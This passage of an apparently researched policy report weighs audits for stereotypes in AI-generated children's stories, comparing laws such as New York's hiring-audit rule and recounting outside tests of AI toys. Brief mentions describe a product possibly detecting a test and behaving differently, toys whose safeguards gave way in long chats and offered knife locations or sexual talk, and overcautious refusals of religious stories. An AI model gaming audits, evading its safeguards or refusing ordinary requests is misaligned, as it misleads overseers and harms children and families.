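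Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024, postponed it in 2025, and then began replacing it with a narrower one. Both versions concern "consequential" decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a school place. They address allocational harm, so they don't cover a company that only writes bedtime stories, no matter how stereotyped the stories are.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. It criticized Colorado's law by name but exempted child safety laws from the proposed override. A state that required bias audits of children's stories would be regulating both bias and child safety,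 so it's hard to predict whether the exemption would cover its law.

The First Amendment is another obstacle. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It rejected the state's psychological studies because they showed at best a correlation and small effects. The evidence on stereotyped stories has similar gaps, so a ban on such stories would probably be struck down too. A requirement to test for bias and publish the results restricts speech less, but courts could also block it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech.

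### China's test of single answers

China's rules for public generative AI services have applied since August 2023. They require companies to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, religion, gender, age, occupation and other characteristics, from the choice of training data to the finished service. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register.

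A national technical standard describes how to test a service and lists 31 kinds of risk, including several kinds of discrimination. Testers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company can run the test itself or hire someone else to do it. Of all these rules, this standard is the closest to a pre-deployment bias test with a pass mark.

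But because testers judge each answer separately, a model that wrote 1,000 animal stories with only male heroes could still score 100 percent. Testers would have to apply the pass mark to the whole collection to detect the missing heroines.

China's separate regulations on minors online restrict violence, obscenity and content that might lead children to copy dangerous behaviour. They don't require any particular balance of characters.

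The table compares the main rules with New York City's law on hiring software.

| Rule | Who is bound | Start | Does it cover bias? | Independent tester? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly companies that sell listed systems or AI safety components | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, mainly in data | Not for education | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
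| EU toy safety regulation | Mainly toy makers | August 2030 | Only if it threatens mental health | Depends on the toy and standards | Set by each country |
| EU Digital Services Act | Services with 45 million or more monthly EU users | Already applies | Yes, as a risk to rights | Yes, every year | Up to 6% of turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act, children's duties | Search engines and services with user content | July 2025 | Abuse and hatred | No | Up to £18 million or 10% of turnover |
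| English standards for schools | Suppliers and schools, as guidance | January 2025 | No measure of stereotypes | No | None of their own |
| California's companion chatbot law | Chatbot operators | January 2026 | No | No | Lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |
| China's generative AI rules | Public AI services | August 2023 | Yes, answer by answer | Optional | Warnings, orders and suspension |
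| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | July 2023 | Yes, in hiring | Yes | $500 to $1,500 per violation |

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of a legal duty to audit AI for bias. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees being considered for promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used.

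The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool screens 880 applicants for interviews.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 81 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |
| Black women | 80 | 12 | 15% | 0.50 |

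The tool selects Black women half as often as white men. If the auditor compared only women with men, the selection rates would be 24.5 and 28.2 percent, a ratio of 0.87, and the disparity would look much smaller. The city therefore requires results for each sex, each race, and each combination of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

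Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without violating this law. The law also doesn't require a margin of error. If the tool had selected three more Black women, their ratio would have risen from 0.50 to 0.63.

### Few audits and little enforcement

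For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports for fewer than 5 percent of them, with 18 reports and 13 notices to candidates in all.

The other 95 percent didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool fits that definition. An employer with no report may have no such tool, may have judged that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

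The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools during the period reviewed. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and three quarters of the calls about these tools never reached the department.

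The size of the fines was probably not the law's main weakness. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. At the highest rate, the fines would exceed the roughly $26,000 cost of the reading app's audit after 18 days. But an employer who expects nobody to check has little reason to compare the fines with the cost of an audit.

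### What would happen with story generators

A law on AI-generated children's stories would face almost the same disputes over scope as New York's law. If it covered products "designed for children," it would clearly apply to a bedtime app, but the company behind a general chatbot could say that its product is for adults, even though parents use it for stories every night. New York's experience suggests that companies shouldn't be able to exempt themselves without saying so. Lawmakers could require any company whose product writes stories on request to register it and either submit an audit or state publicly why it is exempt. Outsiders could then at least tell whether a company had claimed an exemption or failed to submit an audit.

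Waiting for complaints would work even worse for stories. Job applicants know when they have been rejected, even if they don't know why. A parent whose child has heard ten stories about male bears may not notice the pattern, and can't know what stories other families received. Regulators would have to decide for themselves which products to check.

Those checks would be much easier for stories than for hiring. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor normally needs records of real applicants, including their sex and race, which employers may not have. An auditor of story generators can instead generate thousands of stories about invented children. A regulator could do the same through an ordinary account and compare the results with the company's report, as long as the product doesn't detect the test and behave differently. The comptroller's staff could only re-examine what the employers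 had made available.

Publishing bad results would also carry less legal risk for a company that makes a story generator than for an employer. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which gives an employer a reason to avoid an audit or argue that the law doesn't apply. There is no comparable lawsuit over a story with too few heroines. The company would still risk bad publicity, so it would still have some incentive to hide poor results.

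The impact ratio itself wouldn't transfer well to stories. An auditor could treat characters as applicants and the role of hero as the job, but a model that leaves a group out can then score well. Mistral's model wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories. Each story was about one animal, so every animal, female or male, was a hero. Both groups would have a selection rate of 100 percent, and the impact ratio would be a perfect 1.00.

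New York's rules also let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, although they must still report its numbers. This is reasonable in hiring, where a ratio based on three applicants means little. In the University of Washington's animal stories, female characters made up less than 2 percent of the data for Mistral Medium 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1. If lawmakers copied this rule for story audits, auditors of these three models could leave female characters out of the ratios because there were so few of them.

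## Arguments for and against requiring the audit before release

A government that wants fewer stereotypes in AI-generated children's stories can make companies test for them before release. Or it can wait until products are on sale and then monitor them, make companies publish their own results, or let families sue. An audit before release protects the first children who use a product, but companies whose stories are fine have to pay for it too.

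California acted early on a graver danger in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, a companion chatbot law that lawmakers named after a teenager who died by suicide, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. According to CalMatters' summary, the version that lawmakers considered over the summer required a documented risk assessment before the release of any new or substantially modified companion chatbot, as well as independent child safety audits. OpenAI supported the law, although its lobbyists had opposed a related bill in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

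Lawmakers were concerned about self-harm, and grieving families could testify to it. Nobody can identify a particular child harmed by a stereotyped bedtime story, so the case for a bias audit before release needs other arguments.

### Regulation or lawsuits

The legal economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules with lawsuits in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). His choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

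Lawsuits work well when victims notice the harm, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but parents rarely notice an imbalance in generated stories. The company and a regulator can both measure it, although regulators often know less about a product than its maker does. But neither knows how much a given imbalance harms a child, so a regulator is better placed to require a measurement than to choose a pass mark.

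Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates the second consideration, ability to pay. The company let people chat with invented characters, and several families sued it over suicides, self-harm or sexual content involving their children. It settled five cases in 2026. It was once valued at $1 billion, but its bankruptcy filing listed assets between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court document in which the company blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators. The winning bids at auction totaled a little over $52 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

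A company with little money left may be unable to compensate everyone it has harmed. If its managers expect this, the threat of further lawsuits gives them too little reason to be careful. But the alleged harms at Character.AI were very different from a lack of heroines in children's stories. People are unlikely to win damages over stereotyped stories, so the problem of a company being unable to pay them is unlikely to arise.

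Shavell gives an example of how the threat of lawsuits can fail to prevent harm. Suppose a precaution costs one hundredth as much as the harm it would prevent, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. Nobody sues, so the company has no reason to take the precaution. If a story app did $10 worth of harm to each of 20,000 children, the total would be $200,000, but no parent would hire a lawyer over $10. Families could sue together, but they would still have to show that the app, rather than school, television or a relative, had given their children the stereotype.

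In theory, courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising the damages:

Damages = harm ÷ probability that the company has to pay

If only one harmed family in 1,000 won its case, the damages for $10 of harm would have to be $10,000 for the developer to pay for all the harm. A court seems unlikely to award that much over a bedtime story. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out that under negligence law, judges and juries would define how careful a developer has to be. One jury might expect far more heroines than another. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites scholars who favour early regulation partly because harms from AI may be latent, meaning that they are not yet apparent when someone would need to sue.

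The last consideration favours lawsuits. They cost a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives, but only after somebody has been harmed, whereas an audit requirement costs money for every product. Auditing 1,000 story apps at the roughly $26,000 estimated for the reading app would cost about $26 million, even if none of them had ever affected a child.

Shavell concluded that the activities governments regulate heavily tend to involve significant hazards to health or the environment. Stereotypes in generated stories resemble pollution in that many people may each receive a small dose that is hard to trace, but researchers haven't shown a comparable hazard. The four considerations therefore give good reasons to prefer regulation to lawsuits, but they don't establish that regulation is worth its cost, since using neither is also an option.

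Governments can combine audits before release with liability for harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying on one, because regulators lack knowledge and companies can escape lawsuits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even sophisticated checks in advance can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use. For example, an app that remembers a child's favourite stories might produce more stereotyped ones over several months, which only monitoring after release would detect.

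Campaigners may have to choose between independent audits and the right to sue, though. Common Sense Media's original ballot measure in California would have let families sue. The joint measure with OpenAI dropped this right and left enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Giving up lawsuits in return for audits is a good trade for stereotypes, since hardly anyone would sue over them, but a family whose child has died gives up much more.

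### The case for precaution

People who favour precaution argue that a government shouldn't wait for proof of a harm that could be serious. Their case is stronger for children than for adults. A four-year-old can't consent to an experiment or recognise that a story is one-sided, and may hear such stories every night while forming ideas about what different kinds of people can do. Generated stories can also spread faster than books, because an update to a popular model changes the stories for all its users at once.

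Politicians and campaigners have used similar arguments about chatbots and toys. In *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, Senator Steve Padilla, an author of SB 1119, warned against repeating the mistakes lawmakers made with social media. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reports that 52 British MPs and peers want AI chatbot toys taken off sale until they are proven safe. In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year moratorium on such toys. Giella (2026), in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*, reports that Joe Frost of the British nonprofit Alliance4Children welcomed the moratorium, saying that children "must never be the testing ground" for technology that puts their emotional well-being at risk.

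The argument for testing toys before release was not made about stereotypes, and it applies to them only in part. A toy that encourages a child to do something dangerous can cause an injury in one afternoon. If stereotyped stories do harm, they probably do it over months or years, which leaves time to test a product after its release.

Critics of precaution usually argue that it has costs and risks of its own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself because it would also forbid the risks that regulation creates. Newsom made a milder version of this argument in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), he warned that the bill's broad restrictions could unintentionally lead to a total ban on the chatbots for minors.

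In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026), Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, applies the criticism to California's proposed moratorium on AI toys, which has since become law. Hinduja argues that a ban would prevent the research it is supposed to allow time for and would treat careful and careless companies alike, and that children would still have chatbots on their phones and tablets.

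A bias audit lets products stay on sale and lets careful companies show better results, but it could also make stories worse. A company afraid of failing the audit might replace every "he" and "she" with "it", or refuse any request that mentions a religion, so that a Muslim family could no longer get a story about Eid.

Hinduja's example of a better approach is the public testing of Kumma, a teddy bear that told testers where to find knives and talked about sex. After the consumer group PIRG published its findings, the maker withdrew the bear and brought it back within weeks without those faults. But this didn't stop other companies from making the same mistake. A year later, PIRG found that two of the seven toys it tested could discuss sex in explicit detail in long conversations, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026).

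Publicity would probably work less well against stereotypes, because a shocking answer from a teddy bear makes the news and a table of pronoun counts rarely does. Outside testers could partly make up for this if somebody paid them to test story generators regularly.

### An expected-value sketch

A rough calculation comparing one year of a story app with and without an audit can show what the disagreement depends on. The cost of the audit comes from an earlier estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

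| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Children who use the app for a year | 20,000 |
| Chance that the audit finds a real problem | 50% |
| Share of the problem that the company then removes | 50% |
| Cost of the audit | $26,000 |
| Cost of correcting an app that fails | $48,000 |
| Value of preventing a shift of one standard deviation in one child's stereotypes | $1,000 |

The expected cost is $26,000 + 0.5 × $48,000 = $50,000. The benefit depends on d, the average effect of a year of the app's stereotypes on a child, measured in standard deviations:

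Expected benefit = 20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000 × d = $5,000,000 × d

| Effect on the average child (d) | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| 0.001 | $5,000 | −$45,000 |
| 0.01 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 0.05 | $250,000 | +$200,000 |

The audit breaks even at an effect of 0.01. No existing study shows whether the real effect is above or below that.

The other guesses matter less. Either doubling the cost of the audit or halving the chance of finding a problem would raise the break-even effect only to about 0.015. The number of children matters a great deal, but a company can count its users. The audit would break even at an effect of 0.2 with 1,000 children and 0.0002 with a million.

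An effect of 0.01 is also too small for a realistic trial to detect. By the earlier sample-size formula, a trial would need 157,000 children in each of two groups, or more than 15 times as many children as use the app. A trial with 6,280 children per group could show that the effect is at least 0.05, which would justify the audit on these assumptions. If the trial found no effect, the audit might still be worthwhile. Better research would help, but decisions about popular products will probably always require some judgement about how to act under uncertainty.

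The figure of $1,000 is also a value judgement. Someone who would pay only $100 to prevent the same shift would need the effect to be ten times as large to justify the audit. Blodgett and colleagues think a demeaning portrayal is harmful in itself, and a person who agrees could support the audit even if the stories had no effect on children. On the same assumptions, that person would support it if removing the whole problem were worth at least $10 per child.

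If the company in the sketch ran the same audit six months after release instead of before, the children would lose half of the first year's benefit, or $25,000 at the break-even effect. That assumes the app has 20,000 users from its first day. Most new apps start with far fewer, and many never find an audience, so auditing all of them before launch would spend a lot of money on stories that hardly anyone hears. But a new story feature in a chatbot with millions of users could reach many children in its first week. This suggests requiring an audit before release from companies that already have a large audience, and from new companies once they reach a certain number of users.

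### Books, free expression and disagreement about stereotypes

An app maker could object that publishers of children's books don't have to audit them for bias before release. Male animals outnumber female ones by about two to one in popular picture books, and some of those books have been on sale for decades. It therefore seems arbitrary to require a software company to audit the same kind of story.

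The main difference between books and generated stories is that books are public. Parents can read a book before buying it, and librarians, reviewers and researchers all see the same text. A generated story may reach only one family, so nobody else can notice what is missing from it. An audit gives outsiders some of the information they can already get about books. This is a good reason to make companies publish figures, but it doesn't justify holding their stories to a stricter standard than books.

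The risk to free expression is a more serious objection. If a government can set a minimum number of heroines, a later government could set a minimum number of patriotic endings or traditional families and enforce it with the same test. Companies might also avoid any subject that could lower their score. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a related objection to another California law, which restricts social media for under-16s. Lecher reports that the group warned the law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

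A government can reduce this danger by requiring companies to measure bias and publish the results, but letting them choose their own targets. A company could then aim for equal numbers of heroes and heroines, or for some other balance, as long as it said so. The state would still decide which groups a company has to count, so some of the danger would remain. American courts have also blocked some reporting requirements.

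People also disagree about what a stereotype is. Some parents would object to a story in which the mother stays at home while the father works, and others would recognise their own family in it and value it. Le Jeune's team relied on British raters, and families in Jakarta or Lagos have no reason to accept their verdict. A global company that applied one country's standard everywhere could impose that country's values on everyone else.

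Auditors can partly avoid disagreements about values by separating counts from judgements. People who disagree about mothers and work can still agree that 2 percent of the talking animals were female. An audit could require figures on who appears and who solves the problem in each story, and publish ratings of harm separately, with a description of the raters. For family roles, religion and national traditions, I see no neutral standard that a regulator could enforce.

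### False assurance, small firms and more urgent dangers

A passed audit could make parents less careful. If an app carries a "tested for bias" seal, parents may stop looking through the stories before bedtime, even if the audit covered only gender bias in an older version of the app. Short tests can also miss problems that appear later. Kumma's safeguards held at first but broke down over a longer conversation, so a tester who asked one question at a time might have passed it.

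The best protection is to list in the published results what the auditor didn't test and to ban general claims such as "bias-free". The quality of auditors also matters. California has adopted what the governor's office calls the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). These standards can't make a test complete, but they could make it harder for a company to choose an easy one.

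Small firms have reason to worry about the cost. A $26,000 audit costs less than 3 cents per child for an app with a million users, but $26 per child for an app with 1,000. A two-person company that writes stories in Swahili might close. If it did, families who already have few stories in their own language would lose some, and the audit requirement would have made representation worse.

An exemption for apps below a certain number of users would protect most of these firms, and the expected-value sketch also supports one. The exemption would leave some children with untested stories, but a regulator could test small apps itself if it had reason to suspect a problem.

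The most difficult objection to requiring the audit is that regulators have limited staff and more serious harms to check for. Hinduja and a colleague found that three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation or encouragement to harm themselves. An inspector who can either check whether a toy encourages self-harm or count the female characters in its stories should check for self-harm first.

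Supporters of bias audits can reply that the two tests involve much of the same work. An auditor who already has access to a product and generates thousands of responses for a safety test can also count the characters in its stories, which would cost much less than a separate audit. But this reply applies only to products that somebody is already testing for safety. Where no safety test exists, I think the objection succeeds, and a government should introduce a safety test before it requires one for stereotypes.

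### Lighter measures

Several measures would cost less than a mandatory audit of every story generator, or interfere less with what companies write.

| Measure | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Outsiders can compare products | Companies may choose easy tests |
| Labels | Parents see them before buying | Little room for detail |
| Libraries of reviewed stories | An adult has read every story | No new stories on request |
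| Audits of products marketed to children | Covers apps and toys made for them | Misses general chatbots |
| Audits of products bought by schools | Covers stories pupils can't easily refuse | Misses stories at home |

Publishing results works best if every company uses some of the same prompts. Otherwise one company will report on stories about doctors and another on stories about bears, and parents won't be able to compare the results. Outsiders could also repeat a sample of the tests to catch false figures.

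A label could give one or two of these figures, such as the share of stories with a heroine. Shavell notes that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for risky products, and companies would have enough reason to be careful without any liability. Labels give companies some of that incentive, but only if parents read them and care. Hinduja reports that University of Cambridge researchers who watched 14 young children play with an AI toy called for clear labels, along with enforceable standards and tests with children before release. Their labels would tell parents what a toy records and for which age its maker tested it.

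A library of reviewed stories avoids much of the uncertainty of testing a generator. A company could generate 5,000 short stories, have a person read each one, and discard or rewrite the bad ones. At three minutes per story and $20 an hour, the reading would cost $5,000, less than a fifth of the price of the audit. A child who heard one story a night would need more than 13 years to finish them. The company could also count the characters across the collection and correct any imbalance before release. Software could still insert the child's name and her dog's name.

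With a library of prewritten stories, a child can't ask for a story about a dragon who is afraid of spinach and get it a few seconds later. For some families, that is the whole point of a story generator. But because a library also can't tell a child where to find knives, it may be the better choice for a toy aimed at three-year-olds.

Shops can set conditions without a law. In December 2026 TechSpot reported that Amazon now requires approval before anyone can sell an AI toy on its site, a condition it otherwise reserves for products such as life jackets and car tyres. The requirements include content filters and parental controls. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research on AI toys, praised the decision and said the market had been moving "way too fast". Amazon could also ask for figures on stereotypes, although nothing suggests that it plans to. But a shop can change its rules at any time, and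 they don't cover story features inside chatbots.

Limiting mandatory audits to products marketed to children would exempt companies that never intended their products for children. But it would also give the makers of general chatbots a reason to avoid mentioning children in their advertising. A rule based on how many children hear the stories would be fairer but harder to enforce, because companies often can't tell who is listening.

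Audits requested by schools avoid several of the objections. A school that asks for test results before it buys a story generator is acting as a customer, so it doesn't restrict what the company may write for anyone else. It can also choose a target that suits its pupils and explain that choice to their parents. A small supplier could have one audit done and show the results to every school.

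## Who should carry the burden of detecting bias

A school that asks for test results before buying a story generator leaves the testing to someone else. The tester could be the model's developer, the maker of the app or toy, or an outsider such as a researcher or regulator. If none of them tests the generator, the job falls to teachers and parents.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to decide who should carry such a burden in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents and their prevention, which often means placing the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. If a carmaker can prevent an injury with a $10 part, while each driver would have to spend $100 for the same protection, the carmaker should bear the cost, even if careless drivers cause most of the crashes.

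In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to weigh the harm against the cost of avoiding it and act on the answer. This version fits stories better, because someone who can detect a bias may be unable to correct it. The principle only helps to decide who should have a duty, but whether anyone should have one depends on how much harm the stories do.

### Why a family can't do it

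Suppose a father uses the same app to make a bedtime story for his daughter and another for his son. If the app behaves like the average model in *Once Upon a Bias*, a 150-word story has about 4.8 agency words for the daughter and 5.2 for the son. To find out how many stories he would need to detect that difference, we can treat the counts as following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate:

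Stories per child = 7.85 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the average numbers of words per story, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. With the less rounded averages of 4.82 and 5.23, the formula gives 7.85 × 10.05 ÷ 0.41² ≈ 470 stories for each child. The table applies the formula to other types of words that Muthukumarana and colleagues counted.

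| Type of word | Stories needed per child | Time at one story a night |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 470 | 15 months |
| Communion | 450 | 15 months |
| Ability | 310 | 10 months |
| Assertiveness | 195 | 6 months |
| Sociability | 120 | 4 months |

The stories in the study averaged about 186 words rather than 150, which would reduce the number of stories needed for agency to about 380. But real words cluster more than the formula assumes. A story about a knight is full of agency words and one about a sleepy owl has hardly any, so the father would probably need more stories than the table shows. The developer might also replace the model before the father finished. A family with one child could make a comparison only if the parents also requested stories for an imaginary sibling.

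If it takes three minutes to read a story and count the words, 940 stories take 47 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $940 per family, or $18.8 million if all 20,000 families using an app did it. One audit of the app would cost about $26,000 by the earlier estimate, roughly 1/700 of that total. One family could do the work and tell the others, but it would bear the whole cost and get a small share of the benefit.

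Parents have a much better chance of noticing that female characters are missing. In *Neutrality Bites*, about 95 percent of the animals that had a gender were male. If a mother kept a tally of six such animals, all six would be male only one time in 64 with a generator that chose male and female equally often, but nearly three times in four with the models in the study. Since 43 percent of the stories gave the animal a gender, she would need about 14 stories to reach six, or two weeks at one story a night.

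A mother would first have to think of keeping a tally to notice the pattern. Once she knows about it, she can ask for a girl bear, but this helps only her own child, and she has to remember it every time. The app's maker could fix the default once for every family.

### What teachers miss and schools can demand

Teachers see more AI-generated text than most parents do, and the advice they get relies on them to check it. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* tells educators to check everything these tools produce for accuracy, bias and appropriateness before using it. The organization's January 2026 assessment of Google's Gemini for schools found that the product can write lesson plans with subtle biases and create images that reinforce stereotypes, and it also calls for teachers to review the output carefully.

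Common Sense Media's own tests show the limits of this advice. It asked AI teacher assistants to write behaviour plans for hypothetical students. The plans were more punitive for students with names typical of Black Americans, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). A teacher who requests a plan for one student can't see what the tool would have written for another. Education Week (2025) reports that the testers worried more about such subtle problems than about obvious stereotypes in classroom activities, because teachers are more likely to miss the subtle ones.

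Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that the companies said they couldn't reproduce the results. Teachers cannot settle such a dispute. If the testers and the companies agreed on the prompts and the number of repetitions, either side could rerun the test.

A school or district can't change the model, but it has more power than a single teacher because it can refuse to buy a product that comes without test results. Reading a report takes a few hours. If 100 teachers each request five stories a week, the district also has 500 stories a week to examine, although their prompts would not be matched. Schools have some incentive to ask for test results, since they answer to parents and, in some countries, to equality law. A small school may not have anyone who can judge an audit, so it makes sense for districts to set common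 requirements.

### What developers test for

Developers can see more than anyone else because they have the training data, unreleased versions of the model and, depending on their privacy rules, users' requests. If a developer corrects a model, the correction reaches every product that uses the new version, so the cost per child is tiny. OpenAI's study of users' names included story writing among 66 kinds of task, which shows that a developer can run this sort of test.

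Developers have less incentive to detect bias than to detect other dangers. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) observes that their moderation concentrates on legal liability and on explicit harms such as toxic language. Polite stories in which the bears are all male create neither legal liability nor explicit harm.

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other developers promised the White House that they would test their models before release. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten public self-audits by the four companies named here, five of them from Anthropic. The audits contained 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks.

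Shieh and Monroe-White's main criticism is that 17 of the 23 evaluations assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke biased answers, or started from openly harmful material. In one example, a user asks for jokes about a friend's boyfriend, who is Muslim and uses a wheelchair, and the model is supposed to refuse. A parent who wants a story about a star student isn't trying to provoke anything, so these tests are little help in predicting what that parent will get.

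They also criticise the use of software to score harm one text at a time, which can't detect a pattern such as the one Shieh and colleagues found in the roles that models gave to Juan. Some of the scoring software also depended on other companies' models, so a blind spot in one company's model could affect another company's audit. Meta's audit used toxic sentences that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated, and OpenAI's audit relied on Google's toxicity detector.

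The review doesn't show that the companies ignored stereotypes. One multiple-choice question in Google's audit asks whether Nancy or Donald is bad at maths when the text doesn't say, and a model that answers "Nancy" fails. But such questions are very different from the stories children hear. The category of hostile tests is also broad, and the audits cover old models such as PaLM 2 and Claude 3.

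The problem seems to remain, since Desai and colleagues found that commercial releases often include only one bias result, accuracy on the multiple-choice test BBQ. Developers' release documents, often called system cards, would be far more useful to the maker of a story app if they reported who appears in a few thousand open-ended stories.

Even a good test by the developer may not apply to the finished product. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) notes that small changes in test conditions can change the results a lot, that long conversations are hard to recreate, and that users can alter a model's settings after its release. A developer could honestly report good results for a model that tells stereotyped stories once it is built into a toy.

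### The makers of apps and toys

The maker of a story app or toy knows the product's hidden instructions, filters and menus, and roughly how old its users are. It can also make the simplest corrections, such as choosing the hero's gender at random. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the maker is usually best placed to decide what to do about bias and to do it.

Another of Calabresi's ideas supports the same choice. In a 1972 article with Douglas Melamed, he argued that when it is unclear who can prevent a harm most cheaply, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily pay the right party to act. An app maker already has a contract with the developer and can ask for test results or switch to a competitor. Parents would have to find one another and then negotiate with a company that may not know they exist.

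AI toy makers' incentives are a concern. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG says outsiders have "practically no idea" how companies test AI toys before release. She adds that the companies could easily have found many of the faults her team found. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, Giella (2026) quotes the toy maker Miko as saying its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's internal child-safety benchmarks. Miko's statement gives no scores, so parents can't judge the claim.

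Shops can strengthen or weaken these incentives. Miko says PIRG rated its safeguards the most consistent in a 2026 report. Yet Amazon removed Miko's toys, among others, in December 2026, according to the children's advocacy group Fairplay. If careful companies lose their listings along with careless ones, makers gain little from good tests. Amazon's new approval process could reward better products, but Fairplay says it is unclear how the process will work. Walmart says it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements.

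### The bear that came back after a week

The best-known case of outside testing is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it and three other AI toys for PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. After PIRG revealed that the bear discussed sex and suggested where to find knives, FoloToy stopped selling it. OpenAI, whose technology the bear used, suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. About a week later, the bear was back on sale with what FoloToy said were stronger protections, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*.

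OpenAI's rules already prohibited the sexualisation of minors, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had tested the company's teddy bear. PIRG later examined how easily a toy maker could access a model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. A model developer that doesn't ask may never learn that three-year-olds are using its model, and adding a question to a sign-up form takes almost no effort.

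When Kumma returned after a week, the public had only FoloToy's word that it was safer. Daily Voice reports that PIRG's tests a year later supported the company, since the bear now cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. Alilo had also promised a rigorous review after PIRG's earlier tests, but in 2026 its talking bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. The companies had made similar promises, and a second round of outside tests was needed to show which toy had improved.

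A promise to remove stereotypes would be even harder to check, because the tester would have to generate hundreds of stories before and after the correction.

### Which tests looked for stereotypes

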